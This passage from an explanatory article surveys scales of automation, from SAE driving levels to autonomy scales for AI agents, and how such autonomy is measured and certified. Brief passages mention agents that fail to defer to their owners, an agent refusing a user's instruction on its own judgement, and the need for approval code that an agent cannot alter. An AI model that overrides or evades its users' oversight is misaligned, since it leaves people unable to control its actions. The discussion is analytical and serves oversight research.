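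The standard also warns that the word "autonomous" hides a car's dependence on others. SAE would instead call a driving system "cooperative" if it needs outside communication or cooperation for important functions. A robotaxi that gets advice from remote staff can be Level 4, as Waymo's account of its cars implies, without being autonomous in SAE's strict sense. Senator Markey's complaint in his dispute with Waymo is close to saying that such cars are not autonomous in that sense.

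The 2021 edition was still current in July 2026, when the standards catalogues were last checked. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is technically equivalent to it. A revision is under way, and an entry of the same title from DIN, Germany's standards body, says the project started in August 2023. A contract that cites a level should therefore name the edition.

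### Two cars, two numbers and two profiles

Suppose a car has "lane-keeping" and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. Its SAE level depends on what "lane-keeping" means. If the car only nudges the wheel when it is about to drift out of its lane, the scale doesn't count that function, because it acts only momentarily, and the car is Level 1 for its cruise control alone. If the car steers continuously to stay in the middle of the lane, the two functions together make it Level 2.

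A robotaxi that carries passengers around a mapped part of a city with nobody ready to take over is Level 4. The next table compares it with the Level 2 version of the private car across the four stages. The ratings are rough judgements because neither scale includes a test for assigning them.

| Stage | Level 2 car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Medium: it detects lane lines and vehicles ahead, and the driver looks for everything else | High: it scans all round the car |
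| Analysing | Low to medium: it estimates position and distance, but may not recognise debris or a police officer's signal | High on most streets, lower at an unusual scene such as a half-collapsed row of cones |
| Deciding | High for small changes of speed and steering, low for most other choices | High for most choices, about 5 when it waits for a person to confirm that it may go |
| Acting | High: it turns the wheel and works the brakes | High |

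The two cars look most alike at the last stage. Both steer themselves, so an observer could easily confuse them, but a driver who reads a book in the Level 2 car is in serious danger. The four-stage profile shows that the cars differ mostly in how they sense and interpret their surroundings.

The profile also records moment-to-moment changes that "Level 4" omits. When a robotaxi waits at a dark junction for permission, its score for deciding drops for that one choice, while its other scores hardly change. Its SAE level stays the same because the level describes the feature's design, not what is happening at a given moment.

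A single level can also cover very different products, because it describes the driver's duty and not the engineering. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, Mercedes-Benz is introducing MB.Drive Assist Pro, a driver-assistance system that works for whole journeys, in selected Californian cities in December 2026. If the driver has to supervise it throughout, it is Level 2, the same as a car that can only follow its lane on a freeway.

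### Scoring the difficulty separately

In the 2000s a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried to capture what a single level leaves out. Its framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), gives separate scores for mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from people. A thermostat would score high on independence and very low on the other two, while a bomb-disposal robot that a technician steers through rubble would score low on independence but high on environmental difficulty.

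These scores help buyers match a machine to a job. ALFUS also included a summary scale from 0 to 10. The total depends on the weight given to each part and, as with Antsaklis's product of goals and uncertainties, very different machines can get similar totals.

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, whose 2012 report denied that any system is fully autonomous, also advised the Pentagon to abandon the debate over levels. Bradshaw and colleagues report that the task force, which included retired senior officers, engineers and academics, was unanimous. Its members thought the definitions were irrelevant to the real problems and successes they had examined.

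The board's main complaint was that planners had used descriptions from the 1970s as roadmaps. The planners assumed that a vehicle operates at one level and that each level is harder to reach than the one before. But a mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and each can divide the work between human and machine differently. For example, no single level describes a surveillance drone that holds its altitude by itself, follows a route a planner drew that morning and relies on an operator to interpret its video.

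In place of levels, the board proposed a framework that looks at a system in three ways:

- By rank: which decisions belong to the machine, its operator, the operator's superior and the mission commander?
- By phase: how does the division of work change between launch, transit, search and return?
- By trade-off: what does the design give up, for example when it gains efficiency in normal conditions but copes less well with surprises?

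This approach gives a design team better questions to answer, but it takes much longer to apply and doesn't produce a short label that could go on a window sticker or in a statute. It therefore replaces levels only for people who are planning or buying a system.

Bradshaw and colleagues agreed with the board and added seven reasons of their own:

1. Levels treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and physical action, as equivalent.
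2. Their order is inconsistent.
3. They ignore the context of the work.
4. They encourage people to see simultaneous activities as a sequence.
5. They do not address teamwork, which is where many of the current problems lie.
6. They are not centred on the needs of the people who use the machine.
7. They give designers too little guidance.

The most damaging objection to any general scale is that machines can't always be ranked in a single order. A coding agent might spend an hour tracing an obscure fault and then ask permission to change one line, while a ten-line script deletes old files every night without asking. Neither is simply "higher", because the script has more freedom and the agent has far more ability.

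The point about teamwork is nearly as strong. In the Delft block-collecting experiment, students lost track of their software partner when it worked most independently. A designer who aimed only for a higher level would have counted that version as progress. Having the partner report its intentions might have helped the students, but it would not have raised the partner's level.

A scale does not need to provide everything the last two objections require. A classification can be useful without explaining how to build the things it classifies. SAE International states that its standard imposes no requirements and does not judge a system's performance. It also describes its levels as nominal, meaning that the numbers serve as names and do not rank the features by merit, sophistication or order of arrival. The levels are still ordered in one sense, since each hands more of the driving to the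 machine. But Antsaklis treats the numbers as quantities in the sums that gave Level 5 either a small or an enormous lead over Level 4, and the standard does not support that.

### The exchange of 2018

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, debated scales of automation levels in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2018. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop such scales, opened the debate by arguing that they rest on assumptions researchers had not tested well enough. He called for models that could predict how people and automation would perform together.

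Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear power plant control rooms, suggested that researchers might give up on levels entirely, because the scales had offered little to people who design complex workplaces.

Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the four-stage model, replied that experiments did support it, since the degree of automation helps predict how people perform, both in routine work and when the automation fails. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued that the level is a central choice in any design. A designer has to decide whether the machine will suggest, ask or act, even if the level isn't given a number. Sheridan also defended the scales as an aid to thinking about design. He had remarked in 2000 that people took the published levels more seriously than expected.

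The two sides were partly defending different claims. Wickens's evidence shows that it matters how much a machine does and at which stage, which supports the idea of degrees of automation. It doesn't show that the ten numbered steps are the right degrees, or that laboratory results will hold in a power plant. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts are most persuasive for power plants, because a control room has hundreds of automated functions and there is no obvious way to average their levels.

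### Uses that survive

Levels are still useful for describing a division of work in a few words. A driver who hears "level 2" knows to watch the road, and an air-defence crew that hears "level 6" knows the system will act unless they object. Before J3016, engineers had no common terms for such differences. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) credits the standard with giving the field a shared vocabulary, which later grew to cover fleet operations and remote assistance. Wendling told critics of the standard that they couldn't even be having these arguments without it.

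The public has had more trouble with the scale. *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of how drivers, car makers and policymakers use it, notes concerns about its clarity and its ability to accommodate new technology. Wendling concedes that the scale is an engineering document and that its committee could not find a correct way to draw the task of watching the road.

Levels can also help lawmakers assign duties, provided that the law ties them to what a person has to do. Wendling gives the example of German law, which forbids a Level 3 car from handing over to its user during an emergency. In June 2026 governments approved what China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) calls the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. SAE uses the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems*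 (2026) reports that China followed in August with a mandatory national standard. The article's English headline uses "autonomous", the word that SAE rejects.

A law that relied on the level number alone would have a serious weakness, because the manufacturer chooses the level. According to SAE International, the level reflects the designers' intent, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. A company could call a very capable feature Level 2 and so leave responsibility with the driver. Britain's test for self-driving cars is harder to manipulate, because it depends on whether anyone is watching in order to intervene.

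The levels make a poor development roadmap. A company can reach Level 4 without going through Level 3, as Waymo showed by building a driverless taxi service without first selling a Level 3 car. A developer who works through the levels in order may spend years on a feature that depends on an inattentive person taking over promptly, when a Level 4 shuttle on a short fixed route would have been easier to build and more useful.

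Levels also do not measure how well a system performs. A level reflects what the designers intended the system to do, so Waymo's cars did not drop to Level 3 when they drove into closed construction zones. A regulator who wants to know whether a car is safe needs crash rates and test results.

### Common mistakes

Levels apply to individual features rather than whole products. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Calling it "a Level 4 car" would be dangerous on a country road, because its Level 4 feature only handles parking. After a crash, investigators need to know which feature was switched on.

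A higher level means that the machine does more of the job, which is an advantage only if it does the job well. Someone buying a weapon may have good reasons to insist on level 5 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale and refuse level 6.

A campus shuttle that qualifies as Level 4 in Arizona sunshine may be useless in a Minnesota winter. A bid that gives a level without the operating conditions it applies to is therefore incomplete, and so is a comparison of levels between two bids with different operating conditions.

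A level describes how a system is designed to work, regardless of how people use it. A Level 4 prototype with a safety driver is still Level 4, since the driver is there for the test. The label doesn't prove that the company would let the car drive without one. Likewise, someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still the person who is supposed to take over.

Some suppliers advertise "Level 2-plus" for a feature that does nearly everything but still needs supervision. Wendling rejected intermediate levels, saying "There are no in-betweens!" A feature the driver has to keep watching is Level 2, and the plus sign may encourage the driver to stop watching.

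## Setting and measuring the autonomy of an AI agent

Engineers fix a driving feature's level of automation when they design it, but the user of a coding agent can often choose whether it asks before every command or works unattended overnight. Since 2023, researchers have proposed at least half a dozen scales for the autonomy of AI agents. On some of them, the user's choice moves the agent almost from one end to the other, and on at least one it doesn't change the agent's level.

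### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, sets out a scale that several later frameworks borrow. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user, and it names each level after the user's remaining role. In its running example, at each level the user asks the same agent, with the same tools, for a research report on the use of generative AI, and only the division of work changes.

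| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises pages | Control the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan; if the agent meets a paywall, the user decides whether to get the article | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
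| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which areas to explore further | Comment, pause it and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent makes contact only for things like a password or sign-off on a consequential step | Approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision and works its way round obstacles | Read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

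The "user" may be software. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is that agent's user.

Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from the agent's capability and its surroundings. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, an agent's agency depends heavily on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. One that can browse the web, edit files and send email but keeps asking its user for guidance has high agency and low autonomy. A buyer therefore needs to find out how good the agent is at the work, what it can access, and when it has to ask its user for guidance.

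Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction but argue that designers cannot sensibly set the two separately. When people check an agent less often, they correct fewer of its mistakes in time, so it should be able to do less. An agent that reads new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page can run almost unattended, because it can't alter any official record. An agent that files contracts by itself is much harder to justify. Safin and Balta draw this trade-off as a set of curves, which they present as a sketch, without data. Their argument is good advice about which combinations to choose, but it doesn't refute Feng and colleagues' claim, because a careless developer can still choose a bad combination.

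### When capability limits the choice

A developer can make a skilled agent work at a low level of autonomy by requiring it to stop and ask, or let an unskilled program run alone, as a thermostat does for years. But a high level of autonomy is useful only for tasks the agent is capable of doing. An agent that can fix misspelt names in a program but not design faults could usefully work alone overnight on a list of spelling mistakes, but would waste the night on anything harder.

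The middle levels require an agent to judge when to involve its user. An agent that never asks, or that asks before every command, does not need this judgement, so a weak agent can work at either end of the scale and still be unfit for the middle. At level 3 the agent has to recognise when the user's advice would help, and at level 4 it has to recognise which actions are consequential. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists both as open questions. Developers can avoid part of the problem with a fixed rule, such as "ask before deleting anything". Safin and Balta call such a rule a "checkpoint", and they call a pause that the agent decides on itself an "escalation". A fixed rule covers only the dangers that somebody anticipated, and the agent has to notice the others itself.

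*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from the oil company ExxonMobil, turns the limit into a formal rule. Each system gets a capability rating and a permission rating. Capability runs from C1, for something like a pattern-recognition model, to C5, for a system that could run a whole operation. Permission runs from A1, where the system acts only when a person calls on it, to A5, where people write the policies and the system does the rest. The capability rating sets the highest permission that reviewers may consider, and they choose a lower level if the risk is unacceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

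Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems, both of which have less permission than their capability would allow. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a repair by itself (C4), but a supervisor approves consequential actions (A3) because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems rely on. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. Its capability is C3, but it may only advise (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well.

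Taken literally, the cap gives strange results for simple machines. A thermostat would rate C1 at most, which limits it to A1, so it could not switch on the heating until someone told it to. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which is hard to reconcile with their table. The cap makes sense for the open-ended systems they had in mind, but to use it more widely, reviewers would have to rate a system's capability for a particular task instead of in general.

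### Other places to draw the lines

*Position* (2023), a paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues about progress toward artificial general intelligence, names each level on its scale after the role the AI plays. The levels run from 0 (no AI) through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels but does not oblige anyone to use them. A learner driver, for example, still needs a car that does not drive itself. Feng and colleagues contrast their scale with this one, but both let people choose a low level for a capable system.

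The two scales define their highest level differently. Morris and colleagues' level 5 is a fully autonomous AI that needs no continuous oversight but "knows when to consult humans". Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent gives its user no means of involvement apart from the off-switch. An agent that consults its user when it has a good question could therefore reach level 5 on the first scale but not on the second.

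Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt SAE's driving levels. Their levels, A.0 to A.5, depend on how much of the work a system does without direction from its principal, the person or group it acts for. They rate three other properties separately: the system's effect on its surroundings, the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks. Separate ratings distinguish systems that a single scale would treat alike. For example, a program that plays chess against itself all night may be as autonomous as one that controls a power station, but the chess program's mistakes hurt nobody.

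Their rating for effects classifies a system's environment as simulated, physical, or one the system can affect only through human intermediaries. A coding agent with access to a live database fits none of these categories well, because it can destroy real customer records without a human intermediary and without touching a physical object in the ordinary sense.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) includes self-knowledge in its scale of autonomy. A level 2 system handles well-defined pieces of a task. For example, a robot vacuum can clean a room but needs help with a new obstacle. A level 3 system must also decide when to hand control back to a person, as when a surgical robot stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if unexpected bleeding occurs. Level 4 is continuous autonomy that a person can override, and level 5 is full autonomy in all conditions.

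*Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies this scale to agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files. It places them only at level 2, despite their considerable freedom, because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. Getting stuck and waiting was not enough for level 3.

Mirsky also asks what a system should do when its instructions are bad. A guide dog refuses to step into the road in front of a car, even if its handler tells it to. A coding agent might refuse to delete old backups after finding that they are the only copies. Refusals have no obvious place on scales based on how often an agent involves its user, because a refusal involves the user a great deal but is still an independent decision.

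### One coding agent, two settings

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop's checkout tests are failing and fix the fault. The agent works on a copy of the shop's software inside a container, an enclosed environment that keeps its commands away from the rest of the computer. In the afternoon, the agent asks before every command, and the programmer approves or refuses each one. That evening, the programmer starts the same job again with the agent set never to ask, and goes home. The agent keeps a log, and the programmer can stop it from a phone but cannot send it instructions. Both runs use the same model, tools and container.

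The table adds two scales. The OECD's scale sorts systems by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. The other ranks them by the length of task they can complete. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this second scale in a comparison of autonomy scales, with tasks of a few minutes near the bottom and tasks of weeks or months at the top.

| Scale | Asks before every command | Runs overnight | What decides the result |
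|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | 1, though the agent does the planning | 5 | The user's involvement |
| Morris and colleagues | 2, consultant | 4, expert | Who leads, and whether the AI knows when to ask |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.2 | A.4 | How much it does alone, and in what circumstances |
| Mirsky | 1 | 4 by its freedom, 2 if it can't recognise its limits | Freedom and self-knowledge together |
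| Zheng and colleagues | C4, A3 | C4, A4 | Capability and permission, rated separately |
| OECD | Low | Medium on paper, high while the programmer sleeps | Whether a person can approve or stop an action |
| Length of task | Same level | Same level | Capability only |

These placements are judgements, and a few could be different. The hardest to place is the afternoon setting on Feng and colleagues' scale. They write that a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, which suggests level 1. But a level 1 user also plans the work, and this programmer only answers yes or no to the agent's plan, which sounds more like an "approver" at level 4. The scale assumes that users give up planning and approving in a fixed order, but many coding agents take over the planning first.

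The overnight run reaches level 5, the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, but only A.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, because A.4 covers a system that does everything by itself in certain circumstances. Here, those circumstances are the container and the copied software. Feng and colleagues' levels don't account for such conditions, so an agent that works in a sealed container and one that works on the live shop can both be level 5.

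The overnight run gets two ratings on Mirsky's scale, one for freedom and one for ability, because each level requires both. If the agent is like the ones in *Agents of Chaos*, the programmer has given level 4 freedom to an agent with level 2 judgement. A single number would not show that mismatch, which is the most useful information in the table for someone deciding whether to leave the agent unattended.

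Zheng and colleagues' scheme records the change most directly. Capability stays at C4, and permission rises from A3 to A4. A3 assumes that somebody is supervising, and at night nobody is. Someone could still argue for A3, because it allows some unapproved actions if people can reverse them, and Zheng and colleagues regard an agent's changes to stored code as reversible.

### How far the schemes agree

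Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium of ways to evaluate agents, present four of these scales. They sort the first three by whether the levels describe the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. The scales are broadly similar in their order, with more independence at higher levels, and in their extremes, which are doing nothing alone and doing everything alone. However, they use the same terms differently for the levels in between. "Consultant" is level 2 for Morris and colleagues, where the AI is the consultant, and level 3 for Feng and colleagues, where the user is. "Collaborator" is level 3 for Morris and colleagues and level 2 for Feng and colleagues. "A level 3 agent" could therefore mean quite different products, depending on the scale.

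*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), which opposes building agents at the top of any such scale, divides the levels differently. It ranks agents by how little their users contribute and how little code their developers write. In the checkout example, only the user's contribution changes.

The choice of scale matters most when a level triggers duties. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels as one part of a risk rating. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. Level 5 puts an agent in the top tier whatever its other scores, and that tier's controls include third-party checks. A company could try to avoid these controls by adding one trivial approval to an overnight run and calling the agent level 4. The framework limits this by scoring twelve other factors, such as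 whether people can undo the agent's actions. A high score on any one of them also puts the agent in the top tier.

### Reading the code

The most direct way to measure an agent's autonomy is to look at the software that runs it. An AI model produces text, and ordinary code around it determines whether that text is executed as a command, where it is executed and whether a person must approve it first. Cihon and colleagues devised a way to score this code without running the agent, using two attributes that concern impact and three that concern oversight. They tested it on AutoGen, a free framework for building agents.

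| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools | Any code it writes |
| Environment | Container with limits on memory, computing or internet access | Ordinary container | Direct access to the computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always asks | Asks only about ending the work | Never asks |
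| Observability | Explanations or a display for the user | Logs | No logs |

Much of the scoring consists of finding particular settings in the code. AutoGen, for example, has a human-input setting with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". Switching the checkout agent from afternoon to night changes this setting from "always" to "never", which moves the human-in-the-loop score from lower to higher autonomy. If nothing else in the code changes, the other four scores stay the same.

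Three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen. Eight of the ten could run any code the agent wrote, seven could run it outside a container, and seven never consulted the user while working. All ten kept logs or had some kind of display. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, so the people who choose a popular framework's defaults also determine the level of oversight in many products that others build.

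The three raters agreed reasonably well overall, scoring 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They scored 0.67 on orchestration but only 0.30 on actions, because developers can add custom tools that are hard for an inspector to trace. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness, since a safety inspector would first want to know what an agent can do.

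A setting can also mislead. In AutoGen, the "always" setting makes the agent request human input after every step, but if the developer has supplied an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay. The inspector would record a human in the loop even though an absent user had in effect approved every step. Cihon and colleagues raise another difficulty. One agent might need approval only after trying several ways to find some information, while another needs approval for each mouse click. It is not obvious which is more autonomous, and counting approvals would not answer the question.

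### Watching the agent work

Someone who cannot see a machine's code has to infer its level of autonomy from its behaviour. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, proposes a way to do this for machines met "in the wild", such as an unfamiliar drone. An observer would record the machine's actions as a sequence and count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn it into the sequence a person would produce. Pittman converts this count, called the edit distance, into a level from 1 to 5.

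The proposal is theoretical, and it can rate independent machines too low. A larger distance gives a higher level, so a machine that worked entirely alone but behaved exactly like a person would score zero and be placed at level 1. Coding agents would often be underrated in this way, because they learned largely from code that people wrote. Pittman rightly notes that behaviour can establish only a minimum level, because a machine that asked for help today may be able to act without it tomorrow.

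A simpler method is to count how often people step in. Lassiter and Bent describe an intervention rate that includes approvals, reversals and other corrections:

$$\text{interventions per step} = \frac{\text{total interventions}}{\text{total steps}}$$

If the checkout agent runs 200 commands in the afternoon and the programmer approves each one, the rate is 1. Overnight, when nobody is there, it is 0. The rates describe the two settings correctly but do not measure how much help the agent needed. Perhaps 195 of the approvals were for harmless commands that list files, and perhaps the agent needed correcting at midnight.

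Measuring autonomy by how long an agent works before it stops has similar problems, although the data are easy to collect and Anthropic has published such times for its own coding agent. An agent that repeats the same failed repair all night would look more autonomous than a faster model that fixes the fault in ten minutes. The measurement should also exclude time the agent spends waiting for its user's approval. Running time is most informative when the observer also knows what the agent finished and whether anyone could have interrupted it.

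Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which measures how much help an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If the agent reaches the success rate, it is level 5. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who only gives approvals, as at level 4, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The agent's level is the one at which it first succeeds.

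This procedure undermines the claim it was meant to support, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. If that were so, improving an agent's programming skill should not change its level, but a better agent passes this test with less help and gets a higher level. The afternoon version of the checkout agent shows a second problem. With no user, it would wait forever for its first approval and fail. With a user who approves everything, it might well pass, and the test would then put it at level 4, even though Feng and colleagues give a low level to an agent that must always ask. The test is a good measure of how much help an agent needs, but the agent's settings are a better guide to how much freedom its developers have given it.

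### Time horizons measure task difficulty

The most widely quoted figures about independent AI work come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. In METR's original results, the time horizon of leading models doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those results on 20 November 2026. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer, and it finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

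A two-hour time horizon refers to how long a human expert takes, as a METR researcher explains in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, and the model may finish much sooner. The figure also does not measure what people allow the model to do. The checkout agent has the same time horizon whether it asks before every command or never asks, which is why the last row of the earlier table does not change.

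Kasirzadeh and Gabriel more sensibly suggest the length of the tasks a system can complete as a rough measure of how complex its goals can be, and they treat goal complexity as separate from autonomy.

Time horizons give someone setting an agent's level a rough idea of which jobs it could finish alone. But a model at the limit of its horizon fails half the time, and few people would leave a live system overnight to such an agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why there is no figure for 99% reliability. METR would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, so one broken task could distort the result. METR also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, since code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to colleagues.

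The gap is wider for work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR also had models design new AI evaluations for the November update, and that its staff considered none of them useful. A manager could reasonably let an agent repair tests overnight but still want to be consulted when it has to decide what the company should test.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. Each certificate would cover one set of technical specifications, including the model, its instructions and its tools, in one environment. A developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument supported by evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to apply again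 after adding a tool or changing the environment, though a minor change might need only a quick review.

Developers who combine agents from different companies could use the certificates to predict how the agents will work together. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it.

The certificate's "no higher" guarantee is difficult to support with tests alone because, as Pittman observed, behaviour shows only a minimum level, not a maximum. An agent that asked for approval in 10,000 trials might not ask in the next one. Certification would therefore also require something that prevents the agent from acting without approval, such as code outside the model that blocks every command until a person responds. Inspectors would have to read that code and check that the agent cannot change it.

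Certifiers would also have to account for users changing an agent's settings. If a programmer can turn off approvals with one click, a certificate issued for the agent with approvals on doesn't cover how it runs with them off. The developer could lock the setting, or the certificate could cover the most permissive setting available, but then most coding agents would be assigned a high level of autonomy however cautiously people use them. The software that runs the agent could also read the certificate and refuse any setting above the certified level, but companies would have to agree on a common format.

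A coding agent raises a further problem because it can write its own tools. A certificate might list a text editor and a test runner, but an agent could use those to write a small program that sends email. The inspector would need to know everything the agent's code could reach, which is close to the question on which Cihon and colleagues' raters agreed least.

The proposal names government agencies, non-profits and companies as possible issuers of certificates. All of them would need access to unreleased products and enough staff to keep up with frequent new versions. A company that developers pay for certificates would also have a reason to be lenient. The issuers would need a clearer scale too, because one honest inspector could put the afternoon agent at level 1 and another could put it at level 4.

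Even a reliable certificate of an agent's autonomy level would not show that the agent is safe. Feng and colleagues conclude that a level 5 agent that can earn money entirely by itself carries similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do the same after one simple approval from a user. A buyer would still need to know what the agent can access, how often it fails at the intended task, and whether the person approving its actions is likely to refuse any of them.

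## Deciding whether more autonomy is better

Knowing how much a machine does without people doesn't settle whether it should do more. People who favour more autonomy often run together three separate claims:

- Autonomy is good in itself, for machines as it is for people.
- A more autonomous machine is a better machine.
- Giving a machine more autonomy leads to better results.

Someone can accept any one of these three claims and reject the other two. The claim about results matters most to a buyer or regulator, and it needs to be backed by measurements. The other two make it seem better supported than it is.

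### Why people value their own autonomy

Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that a will is autonomous when it gives itself the moral law. A shopkeeper who is honest only for fear of losing customers is following an outside incentive, while one who is honest because they judge that everyone ought to be is following a law they gave themselves. Kant thought this capacity gives people a dignity that nothing else can replace, and that nobody may treat another person merely as a tool.

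The liberal tradition values autonomy because it holds that adults are entitled to run their own lives. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people usually know their own circumstances best, and that choosing develops their judgement even when someone else would have chosen better. He imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the imperfect people of his day for them.

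Both accounts depend on facts about people. Kant's requires a will that can recognise reasons and bind itself to act on them, and Mill's requires a life that can go well or badly for whoever is living it. Autonomy in the engineering sense requires only that a machine perform a task without human intervention, as a thermostat does. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, the company lost business and some passengers lost time, but no one had to justify the restriction to the cars.

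In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face conclude that the value of agency can't be used to offset the risks of building more independent AI agents. Their reason is that philosophers commonly explain agency through beliefs, desires and the ability to act for reasons, and AI agents are not known to have such mental states. AI agents are not known to lack them either, so evidence that a machine had interests of its own would reopen the question, but a high level of autonomy would not be such evidence.

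A machine's independence can still matter a great deal because of its effect on a person's freedom. A blind person who can summon a robotaxi no longer has to ask a relative for a lift. But an assistant that quietly decides which messages its owner sees may leave the owner with less control over their own life.

### Independence as a sign of quality

A more autonomous machine is not necessarily a better one. A landmine acts without an operator, but it is a crude device that can't tell a soldier from a child. A surgical robot is far more sophisticated, even though a surgeon steers it throughout an operation. The belief that more autonomy is better has some basis, because it is hard to build a car that crosses a city without a driver, but the difficulty comes from handling the city's streets and traffic.

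People don't always see independence as a sign of ability. In the Delft block-collecting experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the students most wanted to play again with the software partner that searched for blocks by itself but let them choose the task. One reason they gave was that it was the "cleverest", though the fully independent version could do everything it could and also choose its own tasks.

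### How automation changes the rest of a job

Myth 6 on the list by Bradshaw and colleagues is the belief that a more autonomous machine simply substitutes for human work or multiplies it. They argue that automating part of a job changes what remains. Someone who buys a household robot stops doing the chore but starts setting the robot's goals, monitoring its progress and sorting out its failures. Bradshaw and colleagues reproduce a list, from earlier research on automation, of promised benefits and what people experienced instead. Four of its eight entries are paraphrased here:

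| Promise | Experience |
|---|---|
| The machine takes work off people's hands | People get new mental work, often at the worst moment |
| People can concentrate on the right answer | They have more activities to keep track of |
| People need to know less | They need new skills, and may lack the background to make a decision |
| People make fewer errors | New errors arise from poor coordination between people and machines |

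Even when a machine saves effort, people may not end up with less to do. The researchers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call this the "law of stretched systems": organisations use any improvement to work faster or take on more. If a coding agent halves the time needed to fix a fault, a manager may assign twice as many. That would suit customers, but it would disappoint a company that bought the agent to relieve overworked programmers.

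The same mistake can be expensive in military procurement. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a US Navy programme that began in the belief that more autonomous equipment would let large ships sail with smaller crews. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, point out that operators need a high standard of training to monitor automated equipment and coordinate with it. A navy that cuts both its crews and its training budget because of a new machine is therefore overestimating its savings.

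Myth 7 is that full autonomy is possible and always desirable. Bradshaw and colleagues reply that it is barely possible in the usual sense of the term, and they use the list of promises and experiences to argue that more automation isn't always desirable. One bad case is enough to refute "always", so their argument succeeds. The list doesn't show how often the problems occur or how serious they are. It is a useful checklist for buying a machine, but it can't show that a particular machine is a bad purchase.

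### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers' own mistakes can be a major cause of trouble, even though designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable. They also leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

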